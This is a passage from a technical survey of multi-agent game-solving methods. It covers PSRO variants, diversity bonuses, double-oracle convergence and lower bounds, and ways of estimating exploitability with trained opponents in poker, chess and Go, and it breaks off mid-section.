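One common test uses a table of results between 888 StarCraft policies from AlphaStar's training. A best response is the policy in the table that scores highest against the opponent, so researchers can compute exploitability exactly. Perez Nieves and colleagues reached the lowest exploitability among the methods they compared, with a population of fewer than 50 policies. Yao and colleagues later compared PSD-PSRO with five other methods, including expected cardinality and the combined bonuses of Liu, Jia and colleagues. Over five runs, PSD-PSRO had the lowest exploitability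 and the lowest population exploitability. But the only opponents in this test are the 888 policies and their mixtures, so the results do not measure exploitability in StarCraft itself.

In a second test game, each strategy is a point on a plane with seven humps, and a player has to stay near the centres of the humps while covering all seven. Liu, Jia and colleagues added their bonuses to Pipeline-PSRO, a version of PSRO that trains several responses in parallel. The combined bonuses produced the most varied strategies, but the final mixture had an exploitability of 0.133, compared with 0.132 without the bonuses.

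They argue for judging the population by its best mixture instead. Their measure, population effectivity, is the average result that this mixture can guarantee. Against the strongest opponents they trained, it was −0.546 for ordinary PSRO, −0.125 for Pipeline-PSRO and −0.122 for Pipeline-PSRO with both bonuses, so almost all of the improvement over ordinary PSRO came without the bonuses.

PSD-PSRO did much better on a version of this game with somewhat different payoffs. Its exploitability was 0.409 without the bonus, fell to 0.017 at the best weight, which was 2, and was 0.082 at a weight of 50.

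The weight mattered more in Leduc poker, where exact exploitability is also available. Yao and colleagues ran each setting three times:

| Weight on diversity | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 0.590 | 0.403 | 0.356 | 0.398 | 0.412 | 0.664 |

The best weight on the bonus cut exploitability by 40%, but the largest weight made exploitability higher than it was with no bonus. Even 0.356 is far above the near-zero exploitability of the CFR+ strategy. In the main Leduc comparison, PSD-PSRO was less exploitable than ordinary PSRO, Pipeline-PSRO and rectified PSRO. That comparison left out both earlier bonuses, because expected cardinality did not scale to reinforcement learning and Liu, Jia and colleagues had not released code for complex games. The Leduc results therefore show that a policy-hull bonus can help, but not that it works better than a gamescape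 bonus.

Goofspiel is a card game in which players bid simultaneously for prizes, and every pure strategy has a simple counter-strategy that beats it. With five cards, Yao and colleagues could compute exact exploitability, and PSD-PSRO again had the lowest. With eight cards, they reported only win rates between the final agents. PSD-PSRO won 58% of games against PSRO, 63% against Pipeline-PSRO and 64% against rectified PSRO.

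Win rates like these cannot replace exploitability, and they do not even measure strength consistently. Pipeline-PSRO beat PSRO in 53% of games but did worse than PSRO against PSD-PSRO. The football agents of Liu, Jia and colleagues had the largest goal difference against the built-in teams and won about 60% of matches against other methods, but nobody measured how much an opponent trained against them could win.

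### Choosing additions by estimated exploitability

A developer can try to select directly for low population exploitability, as Global PSRO does (Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In each round, a single network learns responses to 16 mixtures of the current population, one from a standard rule and the rest drawn at random. For each response, the method estimates what population exploitability would be if that response were added. It then adds the response with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent it trained to make that estimate.

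The experiments gave every method the same number of game steps, including those that Global PSRO spends on its estimates. Zhang and colleagues found that Global PSRO reached lower population exploitability than PSD-PSRO across the games they compared. The values for Leduc poker are exact, but those for Goofspiel are estimates from trained opponents. The largest game was Goofspiel with 13 cards. The table gives the average of four runs after half of the budget and at the end, for ordinary PSRO and PSD-PSRO with four rules for choosing the mixture to train against:

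| Mixture rule | PSRO, 77 million steps | PSD-PSRO, 77 million | PSRO, 154 million | PSD-PSRO, 154 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.284 | 0.335 | 0.193 | 0.211 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.498 | 0.562 | 0.366 | 0.309 |
| AlphaRank | 0.188 | 0.251 | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| Uniform | 0.277 | 0.281 | 0.230 | 0.149 |

Global PSRO's estimated exploitability was 0.056 at the halfway point and 0.046 at the end. The diversity bonus had made the estimate worse under every rule at the halfway point, but better under three of the four by the end. This would fit a bonus that hurts performance early and helps later.

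However, most of these differences are too small to trust. True population exploitability cannot rise as a population grows, but the estimate for PSRO with uniform mixtures rose from 0.200 to 0.254 between two later checkpoints, so errors of about 0.05 are possible. Global PSRO's lead over the best PSD-PSRO result (0.046 against 0.149) is about twice that size.

The comparison also changes several things at once, since Global PSRO adds two strategies per round and shares one network among its candidates. In a further test that isolates the selection step, Zhang and colleagues kept the same 16 candidates but picked one at random, and performance fell more than in most of their other tests. Replacing the estimates with exact values brought only a modest gain. A varied set of candidates was useful mainly because the method could identify which of them reduced exploitability. The bonus's weight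 may also have been too low. In Leduc poker, Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.1, although 0.5 had worked better for Yao and colleagues.

### The case for diversity as exploration

Even without a useful guarantee, a diversity bonus may help an imperfect oracle find better strategies. Perez Nieves and colleagues argue that ordinary PSRO tends to get stuck rediscovering strategies it already has, and that rewarding novelty gets it out. They also argue that a weak strategy can lead to a stronger one.

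Yao and colleagues prove that with exact best responses, ordinary PSRO enlarges the policy hull in every round until population exploitability is zero, so repetition of this kind cannot stall training. The defence therefore applies only to approximate oracles, such as a neural network whose training stops at the first decent response and yields a near-copy of an old strategy. Developers use such oracles in large games, and the gains from moderate weights in Leduc poker are consistent with the defence.

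In *Conflux-PSRO*, Huang, Lian and colleagues (2024) object that a diversity bonus pulls the new strategy away from maximising reward, so training effort goes into weak strategies. They illustrate this with a maze in which a person must reach a shelter before a faster monster catches them. The person knows two good routes that still end in capture and a third that is bad. Switching from one good route to the other partway through wins the game. Their method trains a routing policy that chooses among earlier strategies at every decision, then compresses the result into a single new strategy. The new strategy can switch partway through a game, so it can lie outside the policy hull.

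The monster in the maze follows a fixed rule, though, so the example shows how to beat a known opponent rather than how to become hard to exploit. The method also still uses diversity. It picks strategies with high equilibrium probability, then uses distance from the policy hull to choose a varied subset for the router.

Zhang and colleagues took a similar approach in Global PSRO. They trained candidates with diversity weights between 0 and 0.1 but chose among them by estimated population exploitability, so they could reject a candidate that added diversity without lowering this estimate. This improved results most in Leduc poker, while the gains in other games were smaller or inconsistent.

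## When adding best responses leads to an unexploitable mixture

In a finite two-player zero-sum game, double oracle with exact best responses always ends at an equilibrium of the whole game, where its mixture is unexploitable. It needs no diversity bonus to get there, but it can take a very large number of rounds, and the mixture can remain highly exploitable until the last one.

### Why double oracle must end at an equilibrium

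Let x and y be the two equilibrium mixtures of the meta-game in some round, and v the payoff to the first player. The proof has three steps:

1. No member of the first player's population earns more than v against y. A best response that does earn more must therefore be new. The same holds for the second player.
2. Every round in which some player can still gain therefore adds at least one new pure strategy. The game has finitely many, so at some point neither player can gain.
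3. At that point no strategy in the whole game does better than x against y, or better than y against x. The mixtures are therefore an equilibrium of the whole game.

*CAP-DO* (2026), which describes a method for choosing good starting strategies for double oracle, gives an upper limit on the number of strategies a run can add. If the players have n and m pure strategies and start with a and b of them, the limit is (n − a) + (m − b).

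The stopping test adds up what the two best responses gain. This sum, the gap, is twice the mixture's exploitability in the whole game. This holds in any round, so a developer can stop as soon as the gap is small enough.

In the rock-paper-scissors run described earlier, with both players starting from rock, the gap develops as follows:

| Round | Each player's population | Meta-game equilibrium | Best response | Gap | Exploitability |
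|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | Uniform | Any move | 0 | 0 |

The limit is (3 − 1) + (3 − 1) = 4 additions, and this run uses all four. Exploitability stays at its worst value until the last move is added.

Some stopping rules guarantee less. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) notes that double oracle programs more commonly stop when the equilibrium payoff of the meta-game barely changes between rounds. In the example, that payoff is 0 in every round, so such a program would stop in round 2 and always play paper. The same problem arises in any symmetric game where both players have the same population, because the equilibrium payoff is then always 0.

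### The bigger-number game

*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) constructs games in which double oracle takes an extremely long time. In one of them, two players simultaneously choose a number from 0 to n − 1. If they choose the same number, they draw. Otherwise, the player with the bigger number wins 1, or 2 if the numbers differ by exactly one.

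Suppose both populations contain the numbers from 0 to m. The number m beats every other member, so the only equilibrium of the meta-game is to always play m. The best response is m + 1, which wins 2, while anything higher wins only 1. The population therefore grows by one number per round:

| Population | Equilibrium | Most a member can win | Best response | Most any opponent can win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
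| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| … | … | 0 | … | 2 |
| 0 to n − 2 | n − 2 | 0 | n − 1 | 2 |
| 0 to n − 1 | n − 1 | 0 | n − 1 | 0 |

In every round, the newest member is unbeaten inside the population, but its exploitability is 2, the worst possible value, until the top number joins. A more cautious mixture helps only a little. For example, when the population contains 0 and 1, playing 0 two thirds of the time lowers exploitability to 4/3. Population exploitability cannot fall below 1 without the top number, because the top number wins at least 1 against every other number.

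The rules can be short even when n is huge. The players write their numbers in binary, one digit at a time from the left, without seeing each other's digits. The result can be determined by tracking only whether the numbers are equal so far, one player is ahead but might still finish exactly one ahead, or one player is sure to finish further ahead. With 20 digits, the game needs only about 100 positions, but each player has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 pure strategies. Starting from 0, double oracle needs 1,048,575 rounds of adding strategies.

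Starting from random numbers does not help much. The larger of two random starting numbers is on average two thirds of the way up, which leaves about 350,000 numbers to climb. Zhang and Sandholm prove that with k digits the expected number of rounds grows in proportion to 2ᵏ. The equilibrium and the best response are unique in every round, so a different tie-breaking rule would not change this.

The climb is slow because the best response to a mixture is never more than one above the mixture's biggest number. If that number is t, then t + 1 wins more than 1 on average, while every number above t + 1 wins exactly 1. This is true of any mixture, so the choice of mixture doesn't cause the slowness. Cycles don't cause it either, since a bigger number always beats a smaller one. Fictitious play and plain self-play with exact best responses also climb one number at a time, and Global PSRO, which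 adds two strategies per round, climbs at most two. A less exact oracle could end the climb at once by returning the top number, which wins 1 instead of 2.

A person would immediately see that the highest number is best, so the game is a worst case rather than a typical one. Zhang and Sandholm report that double oracle usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds in practice, even in games with too many positions to list.

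### Lower bounds that depend on ties

Their other examples have simpler structures, but most of them require unlucky choices when several equilibria or best responses are equally good. In each of the following games, double oracle can take a number of rounds exponential in k:

| Game | Type of game | Choices that must be unlucky | Gain still available to a player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the string | Zero-sum, nothing hidden | None | Shrinks steadily |
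| Weak bigger number | Zero-sum, nothing hidden | Best responses | Constant |
| Incrementing | Not zero-sum, tree | Start and equilibria | About 1/k |
| Hidden matching pennies | Zero-sum, nothing hidden, tree | Start, equilibria and best responses | 2/k |

In a string-guessing game, one player chooses k binary digits and the other tries to guess them all. At equilibrium the first player mixes evenly over all 2ᵏ strings, so double oracle must add every string to reach the equilibrium exactly, but it needs far fewer for a good approximation. Once both populations contain the same t strings, exploitability is 1/t, so 100 strings reduce it to 0.01.

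In the weak bigger number game, the player with the bigger number wins 1, whatever the margin. Any number above the opponent's highest is therefore a best response, and the run is slow only if the oracle keeps returning the next number up. If both players share a population that starts at 0 and the oracle picks a higher number at random, reaching the highest of 1,048,576 numbers takes about 14 rounds on average.

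In **games in tree form**, each position can be reached in only one way, as in the usual description of poker. The last game in the table starts by randomly drawing one of k situations. One situation is matching pennies, and the first player can win all the others by always playing 1. In the unlucky run, the second player keeps adding best responses that bring no gain, and the first player needs exponentially many rounds to find a useful reply.

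Zhang and Sandholm point out that the last lower bound disappears if double oracle adds only strategies that gain at least some fixed positive amount. They leave open whether this simple change guarantees fast convergence in every zero-sum tree game. Two more elaborate versions, sequence-form and extensive-form double oracle, are already guaranteed to converge in a number of rounds at most polynomial in the size of the tree. The worst case for poker-like games is therefore much less discouraging than the bigger-number game suggests.

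### Rules that use only the population's payoff table

In the bigger-number game no choice of mixture would help. In other games the choice is decisive, and a rule that looks only at the population's payoff table can be led astray. To prove the theorem mentioned earlier, that some game forces such a rule to add every strategy or keeps it from ever reaching an equilibrium, Zhang and colleagues build the game while watching the rule at work:

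1. Start with one strategy and a second that beats it.
2. Give the rule the current payoff table and see which mixture it chooses.
3. If an existing member already does well enough against this mixture, let the oracle return that member. The round then adds nothing new.
4. Otherwise, create a strategy that beats every existing member, is the best response to this mixture, and was not a best response to any earlier one.
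5. Repeat until the game has N strategies.

Step 4 creates the new strategy by solving a set of linear inequalities, and the proof shows that a solution always exists. The last condition keeps the new strategy from changing what the oracle would have returned in earlier rounds. The final strategy beats all the others, so always playing it is an equilibrium, but the rule cannot reach it until every other strategy is in the population. If the rule never leaves step 3, it never reaches an equilibrium.

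The construction works because the rule must produce a mixture before the payoffs of the missing strategies are fixed. A second theorem shows that the difficulty often lies in the rule rather than the game. For any odd number S up to N, Zhang and colleagues construct a game that defeats the given rule in this way, has an equilibrium mixing S strategies, and allows another rule to finish within S + 2 additions. In a game with 100 strategies and S = 1, the first rule needs 99 additions and the second at most 3. The faster rule mixes three early strategies so that the equilibrium strategy is the best response.

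A developer could not use the faster rule in practice, because choosing its mixture requires the payoffs of the whole game. For the candidate-and-selection approach of Global PSRO, Zhang and colleagues bound the expected number of additions on these constructed games by

2 + 2S / (1 − (1 − c)^(K − 1))

or by N − 1 if that is smaller. K is the number of mixtures tried, and c is a constant that depends on the game. With S = 1 and K = 16, the bound is 4.5 additions if c = 0.1. If c = 0.001, the formula gives 136, which is worse than the 99 additions that suffice for a game with 100 strategies. The theorem assumes exact best responses and exact population exploitability, and in an unfamiliar game a developer would not know c.

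### Progress from covering a Nash cluster

If reaching an equilibrium would take too long, a developer may be satisfied with steady progress. Such progress is guaranteed if the population contains a whole Nash cluster and each new strategy beats the whole population. This follows from the earlier result of Czarnecki and colleagues that a strategy which beats every member of a Nash cluster belongs to an earlier cluster.

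The new strategy beats every member of the cluster, so it also beats every mixture of them, including the cluster's equilibrium. But that equilibrium loses to no strategy that was still available when the method computed it, so the new strategy can't have come from the same cluster or a later one, whose strategies were all available then.

The population needs to cover a whole cluster. In the earlier example, V was at the top, the cycle of W, X and Y came second, and Z came last. If the population contains W, X and Y, only V beats all three. If it contains only W, Z also beats everything in the population, and training can move from the second cluster down to the third.

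The theorem does not guarantee that a suitable new strategy exists. Suppose A wins 2 against D but loses 1 to E, while B wins 2 against E but loses 1 to D. A and B draw with each other, as do D and E. The clusters are {A, B} and {D, E}. No pure strategy beats both D and E, so an oracle that returns only pure strategies would get stuck at {D, E}, one cluster below the top. An even mixture of A and B beats both D and E by ½ on average.

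Czarnecki and colleagues also study simpler games made up of layers, in which every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Training replaces one member at a time with a strategy that beats the whole population. They prove that this reaches the top if the population is at least as large as the widest layer it may have to pass through. Their statement allows the new strategy to replace any member, but training can then cycle forever. If a population contains rock and two weaker strategies, paper can replace rock, scissors can replace paper, and rock can replace scissors, which restores the original population. Replacing the oldest member, as they did in their experiments, prevents this.

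Those experiments used the same payoff tables as the Nash clustering. Training started with a population of the weakest programs and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest program that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, while populations above a certain size reached the strongest programs in almost all of the board games. In the disc game, no population size prevented cycling. In a game that followed Elo ratings exactly, a single strategy was enough.

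Nobody can check the coverage condition during ordinary training, because computing the clusters requires the payoffs of all strategies in the game. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that there is no simple way to find even the size of the widest layer without going through the entire game tree, and anyone who can do that could solve the game directly.

### When the oracle misses a response

Exact best responses are also infeasible to compute in large games, so the proof that double oracle ends at an equilibrium no longer applies. If the oracle misses a profitable deviation, the measured gap can be zero when the true gap is positive. Bighashdel and colleagues call the resulting mixture a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium, a term from earlier work that means only that the search found no profitable deviation with the available computing resources.

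The paper states a weaker condition under which PSRO with a Nash equilibrium still converges in finite games. The oracle must always have a non-zero chance of finding a profitable deviation when one exists, and training must continue for long enough. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors population contains rock and paper, and each training run has a 1% chance of discovering scissors. Continued training will almost certainly find it eventually, but a developer who gives up after ten failed runs will stop too early 90% of the time. Reducing that risk to 5% would take about 300 runs. In a real game, the developer does not know the 1% figure, so they cannot tell from a series of failures how likely it is that a profitable deviation remains.

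An oracle with known accuracy would still provide a certificate. If its responses always earn within δ of the best possible payoff, the true gap exceeds the measured one by at most 2δ. Reinforcement learning does not normally guarantee a known δ.

Solving the meta-game only approximately is less of a problem. Online double oracle, an earlier method, adjusts the mixture a little in each round instead of solving the meta-game from scratch. In *Virtual Double Oracle*, Wang and colleagues state that after T rounds, this method's exploitability is at most proportional to √(m ln m / T), where m is the size of the larger final population. This is consistent with the exponential lower bounds because m can be exponentially large. In the 20-digit bigger-number game, m ln m is over 14 million once the population is complete, so the bound guarantees little until T is at least that large.

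### Population methods against policy gradients

The 7,000 training runs of Rudolph and colleagues show how these difficulties affect neural networks. The study compared seven algorithms, including PSRO to represent double oracle, NFSP to represent fictitious play, and three policy-gradient methods trained by self-play (PPO, PPG and MMD). Each algorithm first ran with 50 settings and three random seeds per game, for 5,250 runs. Its five best settings in each game then ran again with ten new seeds, for another 1,750. Every run lasted 10 million steps, and software computed the exact exploitability of the result.

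The three policy-gradient methods were about equally good, and no other method outperformed them in any of the five games. NFSP matched them or came close in a few cases. PSRO did poorly in most of the games, including both versions of phantom tic-tac-toe, in which players cannot see each other's marks.

The table covers the four board games. An information state is a situation that a player can tell apart from others, and "abrupt" means that a player who tries to use an occupied cell loses the turn. The PSRO columns show the exploitability that the best tenth and the best half of the 50 settings achieved. The last two columns are for fictitious play, which uses exact best responses, and discounted CFR, a relative of CFR+. Both methods store the whole strategy as a table and ran for 512 iterations.

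| Game | Information states | PSRO, best tenth | PSRO, best half | Exact fictitious play | Discounted CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 0.72 | 1.00 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.001 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.10 | below 0.001 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.29 | below 0.001 |

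An exploitability of 1 means the best opponent wins every game. For comparison, MMD reached about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt Dark Hex. These two figures were measured against trained opponents, so the true values may be higher. The values in the last two columns may be up to twice the correct ones, because the description of the software leaves out the factor of ½.

Even so, exact fictitious play was far less exploitable than PSRO in all four games. Averaging over past best responses can therefore work reasonably well here, and much of PSRO's poor result probably comes from its approximate oracle and limited training budget. When Rudolph and colleagues let the oracle train each new member for up to 160,000 games instead of 8,000, the best tenth of settings became more exploitable in all four games, with exploitabilities between 0.88 and 0.97. A likely reason is that longer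 training for each member left time for fewer members.

The type of oracle may matter too. Rudolph and colleagues used DQN, which learns the value of each action and normally plays the one with the highest value. Its strategies are therefore almost deterministic, so the population needs many of them to mix well. PSRO found equilibria on some seeds in ordinary Dark Hex, the only one of the four board games where the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins.

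Policy gradients had performed badly in earlier comparisons, possibly because of the settings used. The best results came with a weight between 0.05 and 0.2 on the bonus for randomness, but popular software libraries use defaults between 0 and 0.01. Rudolph and colleagues caution that PSRO might also improve with settings further from its defaults. In preliminary tests, all the algorithms were still improving after 10 million steps.

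### Mixture rules written by a language model

One way to improve PSRO is to search for better rules for choosing the mixture. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. They scored each program by exploitability after 100 rounds of PSRO on four small games. The system could change both the mixture that new strategies train against and the mixture used for evaluation.

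Li and colleagues tested the resulting rule, SHOR-PSRO, on 14 games that had played no part in the search, removing its mechanisms one at a time to see which mattered. Typical exploitability was about 18 times higher without the rule's core, a form of regret matching. Removing two of the more elaborate additions slightly lowered exploitability, which suggests that the language model had fitted them to the four training games.

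They then wrote a simpler rule by hand, PM-PSRO, which works as follows:

1. Compute each member's payoff against the opponent's current mixture, and subtract the average over all members.
2. Add the result to a running total for each member.
3. Play the members with positive totals, in proportion to those totals, and return to the first step.
4. After a number of steps that grows with the population, use the average of all the mixtures.

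Typical exploitability on the 14 games was about 13% lower than with SHOR-PSRO. Across all 18 games, both rules ranked in the top three when compared with established rules such as Nash equilibrium and uniform weights, and each had the lowest exploitability in 12 of them.

These experiments all used exact best responses and exact payoffs in games with fewer than 350,000 information states, so they do not address the oracle problems that probably hurt PSRO's performance in the larger games Rudolph and colleagues studied. Li and colleagues ran the search only once and offer no proof of convergence. PM-PSRO also chooses its mixture using only the population's payoff table, so the worst-case theorem of Zhang and colleagues applies to it.

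### Whether populations are necessary

Czarnecki and colleagues say that the shape of real games explains why training needs populations. Their theorems support a narrower claim, that a learner can cycle through the same strategies if it keeps too few of its old opponents. The theorems concern learners that use deterministic strategies, each of which must beat the ones before it.

A cycle makes it necessary to mix strategies, but a single network can do the mixing. In rock-paper-scissors, one policy that plays each move a third of the time is unexploitable. The same is possible in larger games if players remember their own moves and what they have seen, because every mixture of complete plans then has an exactly equivalent single policy that chooses actions with suitable probabilities.

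Rudolph and colleagues show that training can also find good policies of this kind without a population, so populations are not always necessary in nontransitive games. They may still be useful, since the study tested only the original PSRO, and its games are tiny compared with StarCraft, where nobody can compute exact exploitability.

Having a population is not enough either, as the bigger-number game shows. Double oracle's final mixture is trustworthy because the algorithm searches the whole game for a best response to it. A developer can run the same search against a single network trained by self-play.

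## Estimating exploitability with a trained opponent

In games too large for a computer to find an exact best response, researchers stop a program, called the victim, from learning further. They then train an opponent to exploit it and measure how much that opponent wins.

### Why an exact answer requires the whole game

In a game with hidden information, the best move depends on what the opponent probably holds, and that depends on the opponent's strategy. Suppose a poker opponent is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, always bets the strong one, and bets the weak one half the time. After a bet, the opponent's hand is strong with probability 1/(1 + ½) = ⅔. If the pot now holds 3 chips and calling costs 1, a player who can beat only the weak hand gains ⅓ · 3 − ⅔ · 1 = ⅓ chip on average by calling. If the opponent bet the weak hand only a fifth of the time, calling would lose ⅓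 chip on average.

An exact best response applies the same reasoning to every decision:

1. For each situation the player can face, use the victim's action probabilities to calculate how likely each hidden state is.
2. At the last decisions of the game, choose the action with the highest average payoff.
3. Use those payoffs to choose at the decisions before them, and continue back to the start.

The calculation has to cover the whole game. If part is left out, a victim that plays perfectly everywhere else may make a losing mistake in that part, and the best response may be to steer the game there.

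The table combines game sizes and running times from Timbers et al. and Rudolph et al. Some sizes are in decision points and others are in information states, but the games differ in size by far more than these units do.

| Game | Size | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 936 information states | 30 microseconds |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27 million information states | 47 seconds |
| Limit Texas hold'em, two players | 10¹⁴ decision points | Barely feasible |
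| No-limit Texas hold'em, two players | 10¹⁶⁰ decision points | Out of reach |
| Go | 10¹⁷⁰ decision points | Out of reach |

### What a trained opponent proves

If a trained opponent wins x per game on average over the two seats, the victim's exploitability is at least x, because a best response would win at least as much. If the opponent fails to win, the victim may still be highly exploitable. For example, rock and paper can't beat a player that always chooses paper, but scissors beats it every time.

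The opponent has to play both seats, because in games such as 3x3 Dark Hex the first player can win every time even against perfect play.

The opponent must also have trained against this particular victim. *BluffJAX* (2026), a collection of hidden-information games for AI research, includes exact exploitability for two small poker games. In its other six games, the programs play a fixed opponent that was trained beforehand. Because that opponent was not trained to exploit the victim, its results give a particularly loose bound on exploitability.

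Luck can make the bound too high. Suppose a researcher trains ten equally good opponents, measures each one's winnings with a standard error of 0.02, and reports the highest figure. That figure will exceed the true value by about 0.03 on average. Re-estimating the selected opponent's winnings from new games alone removes this bias.

Wang, Ma and Wellman's test on Leduc poker showed that lower bounds on exploitability can also rank programs in the wrong order, because some weaknesses are harder to find than others.

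### Local best response in poker

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a method that needs no training. Their local best response looks one action ahead in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, where each player holds two private cards. It works as follows:

1. Give equal probability to every hand the victim could hold, out of 1,326 possible pairs of cards.
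2. After each action by the victim, multiply the probability of each hand by the probability that the victim takes this action with it, then rescale the results to sum to 1.
3. Calculate the chance of winning against this range of hands by dealing out all possible remaining cards.
4. Estimate the value of calling and of several bet sizes, on the assumption that the victim either folds at once or both players only check and call from then on.
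5. Choose the action with the highest value, or fold if none is positive.

If the pot holds P chips, calling costs c, the victim folds to a bet with probability f, and w is the chance of beating the hands that do not fold, then the estimated value of adding a bet of a chips is

f · P + (1 − f) · [ w · (P + a) − (1 − w) · (c + a) ]

With 10 chips in the pot, nothing to call and a 45% chance of winning, checking is worth 4.5 chips. If a bet of 10 makes the victim fold 60% of the time and wins 30% of the remaining hands, it is worth 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · (0.3 · 20 − 0.7 · 10) = 5.6 chips, so the method bets.

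The method needs the victim's action probabilities for every possible private hand, both in the current situation and after each bet it considers, but it does not need the victim's program code. Apart from the victim's strategy, it uses only information that a legal player could have, so its average winnings are a valid lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

Lisý and Bowling tested programs from an annual poker competition. In 2016, the winner of each match between the top three programs won by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets.) The table shows how many big blinds per hand local best response won when it chose among 56 bet sizes. In the last column, it only checked and called during the first two of the four betting rounds.

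| Victim | Betting in all rounds | Betting in the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 0.62 | 5.06 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 0.57 | 4.68 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 0.76 | 3.76 |
| Act1 2016 | 2.43 | 3.30 |

A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75, so these programs were over four times as exploitable. Most of their losses came from the way they group similar hands together to save memory. Local best response won about as much from the Hyperborean programs when it used only bet sizes they were designed to handle.

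The table also shows how far the bound can fall below the true exploitability. An exact best response can never do worse when it has more options, but local best response won far less when it could bet in every round. It bet too early, before the later cards and the victim's actions had revealed more about the hands.

In a further test, the victim distinguished every hand but had planned for only two bet sizes, the size of the pot and all remaining chips. Local best response failed completely when limited to the same options, losing 0.54 big blinds per hand, while an exact best response won 0.09. When Lisý and Bowling allowed local best response 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2.40, revealing a very large weakness that had not shown up with the restricted options.

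### Learning to exploit a fixed program

Timbers and colleagues replaced the poker rules of thumb with search and learning, so that their method, approximate best response, works in many games. The victim stays fixed, as opponents do in PSRO, while the new opponent trains in a loop:

1. Before each simulated continuation, draw the hidden information from its exact distribution, given the victim's strategy and everything the opponent has observed.
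2. Explore continuations with Monte Carlo tree search, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate results.
3. Play a move that the search favours.
4. Train the network to predict the search's choices and the final result of the game.

The first step needs the victim's action probabilities for every hidden state that is consistent with the observations, and the list of those states must fit in memory. Chess and Go don't need this step because they have no hidden information. The search used the victim's move-suggesting network to predict its replies, but the games were played against the full program, which also ran its own search.

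Timbers and colleagues could compare the trained opponent's result with that of an exact best response in Leduc poker and Liar's Dice. The table gives both results, averaged over the two seats. The label "Table" means that the opponent stored a separate estimate for each situation instead of using a neural network.

| Game and victim | Opponent's storage | Found | Exact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
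| Leduc, random play | Table | 2.36 | 2.37 | 99.6% |
| Leduc, random play | Network | 2.04 | 2.37 | 86% |
| Leduc, A2C network | Network | 2.23 | 2.39 | 93% |
| Liar's Dice, random play | Table | 0.76 | 0.78 | 97% |
| Liar's Dice, random play | Network | 0.74 | 0.78 | 94% |
| Liar's Dice, A2C network | Network | 0.77 | 0.79 | 97% |

These shares are high, but the victims were random players or networks slightly more exploitable than random players. Such victims make large mistakes in many situations, so an opponent soon wins enough to learn from. A strong program may have a single rare weakness, and these tests do not show what share of its exploitability the method would find.

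They also compared the two methods in a version of no-limit hold'em with two bet sizes and about 4 × 10¹³ information states. The victims followed rules simple enough to give a known exploitability:

| Victim | Local best response | Approximate best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 99.7% | 100% |
| Always calls | 99% | 69% |
| Plays at random | 65% | 99% |

Local best response did well against the player who always calls because it assumes its opponent will always call. Exploiting the random player required planning several steps ahead, which local best response does not do. Taking the better result for each victim recovers about 99% or more in every case. Both results are lower bounds, so the larger one is still valid, and running more methods cannot make the estimate worse.

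### Chess, and whose rules define Go

For chess and Go, Timbers and colleagues trained their own copies of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns by self-play and searches ahead before each move. In chess, an opponent trained with their method learned to beat a version saved after 50,000 training steps, but not versions saved after 100,000 steps or more. They attribute this to the opponent never winning a game at first, so it had no successes to learn from.

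The later versions almost certainly had weaknesses. The chess program beat Stockfish, a leading chess engine, only up to strength level 5. The search method was also imperfect in chess, since it drew about 10% of its games against an opponent that moved at random.

In Go, the victim's network won every game against two established programs even without searching ahead. The trained opponent still learned to beat the victim reliably, however much search the victim used. The opponent avoided passing until the board was almost full. When both sides then passed, the game ended and the computer counted the stones on the board. Human players would first have removed the opponent's dead stones, which could not escape capture, and the victim would have won.

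The victim's network predicted a certain win almost until the end. It gave passing such a low probability that the search hardly examined the move before the final turns, and it misjudged the position that passing would lead to. In one game, a longer search lowered the estimated chance of winning to 0.23, but the program still passed because the search had already visited that move so many times based on earlier estimates. Timbers and colleagues suspect that such positions appeared only early in training and that the network later lost the ability to recognize them as losses.

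Whether this counts as a weakness depends on which scoring rules define the game. Under the computer's rules, the victim lost, so its exploitability in that game was high. Those wins provide no lower bound for Go as people usually score it, because a different rule defines a different payoff. Measuring exploitability in that game would require a new search under the human rule. The same question applies to some later attacks on the Go program KataGo.

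### Training against a learned response

A developer can also use an estimate of exploitability as a training objective. In *ApproxED* (2023), Martin and Sandholm train a strategy to reduce the estimate while one or more responses train to increase it. If x lists the players' strategies and y their possible replies, the total gain from switching is

φ(x, y) = Σᵢ [ uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x) ]

where x₋ᵢ means the strategies of everyone except player i. The largest possible value of φ is twice the exploitability in a two-player zero-sum game. The strategies x therefore train to lower φ, and the replies y to raise it.

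Training a single reply this way can go in circles. Suppose each player picks a number, and the first player's payoff is their product. Whenever the first number changes from positive to negative, the second player's best reply changes from negative to positive and has to be learned again. Martin and Sandholm offer two remedies:

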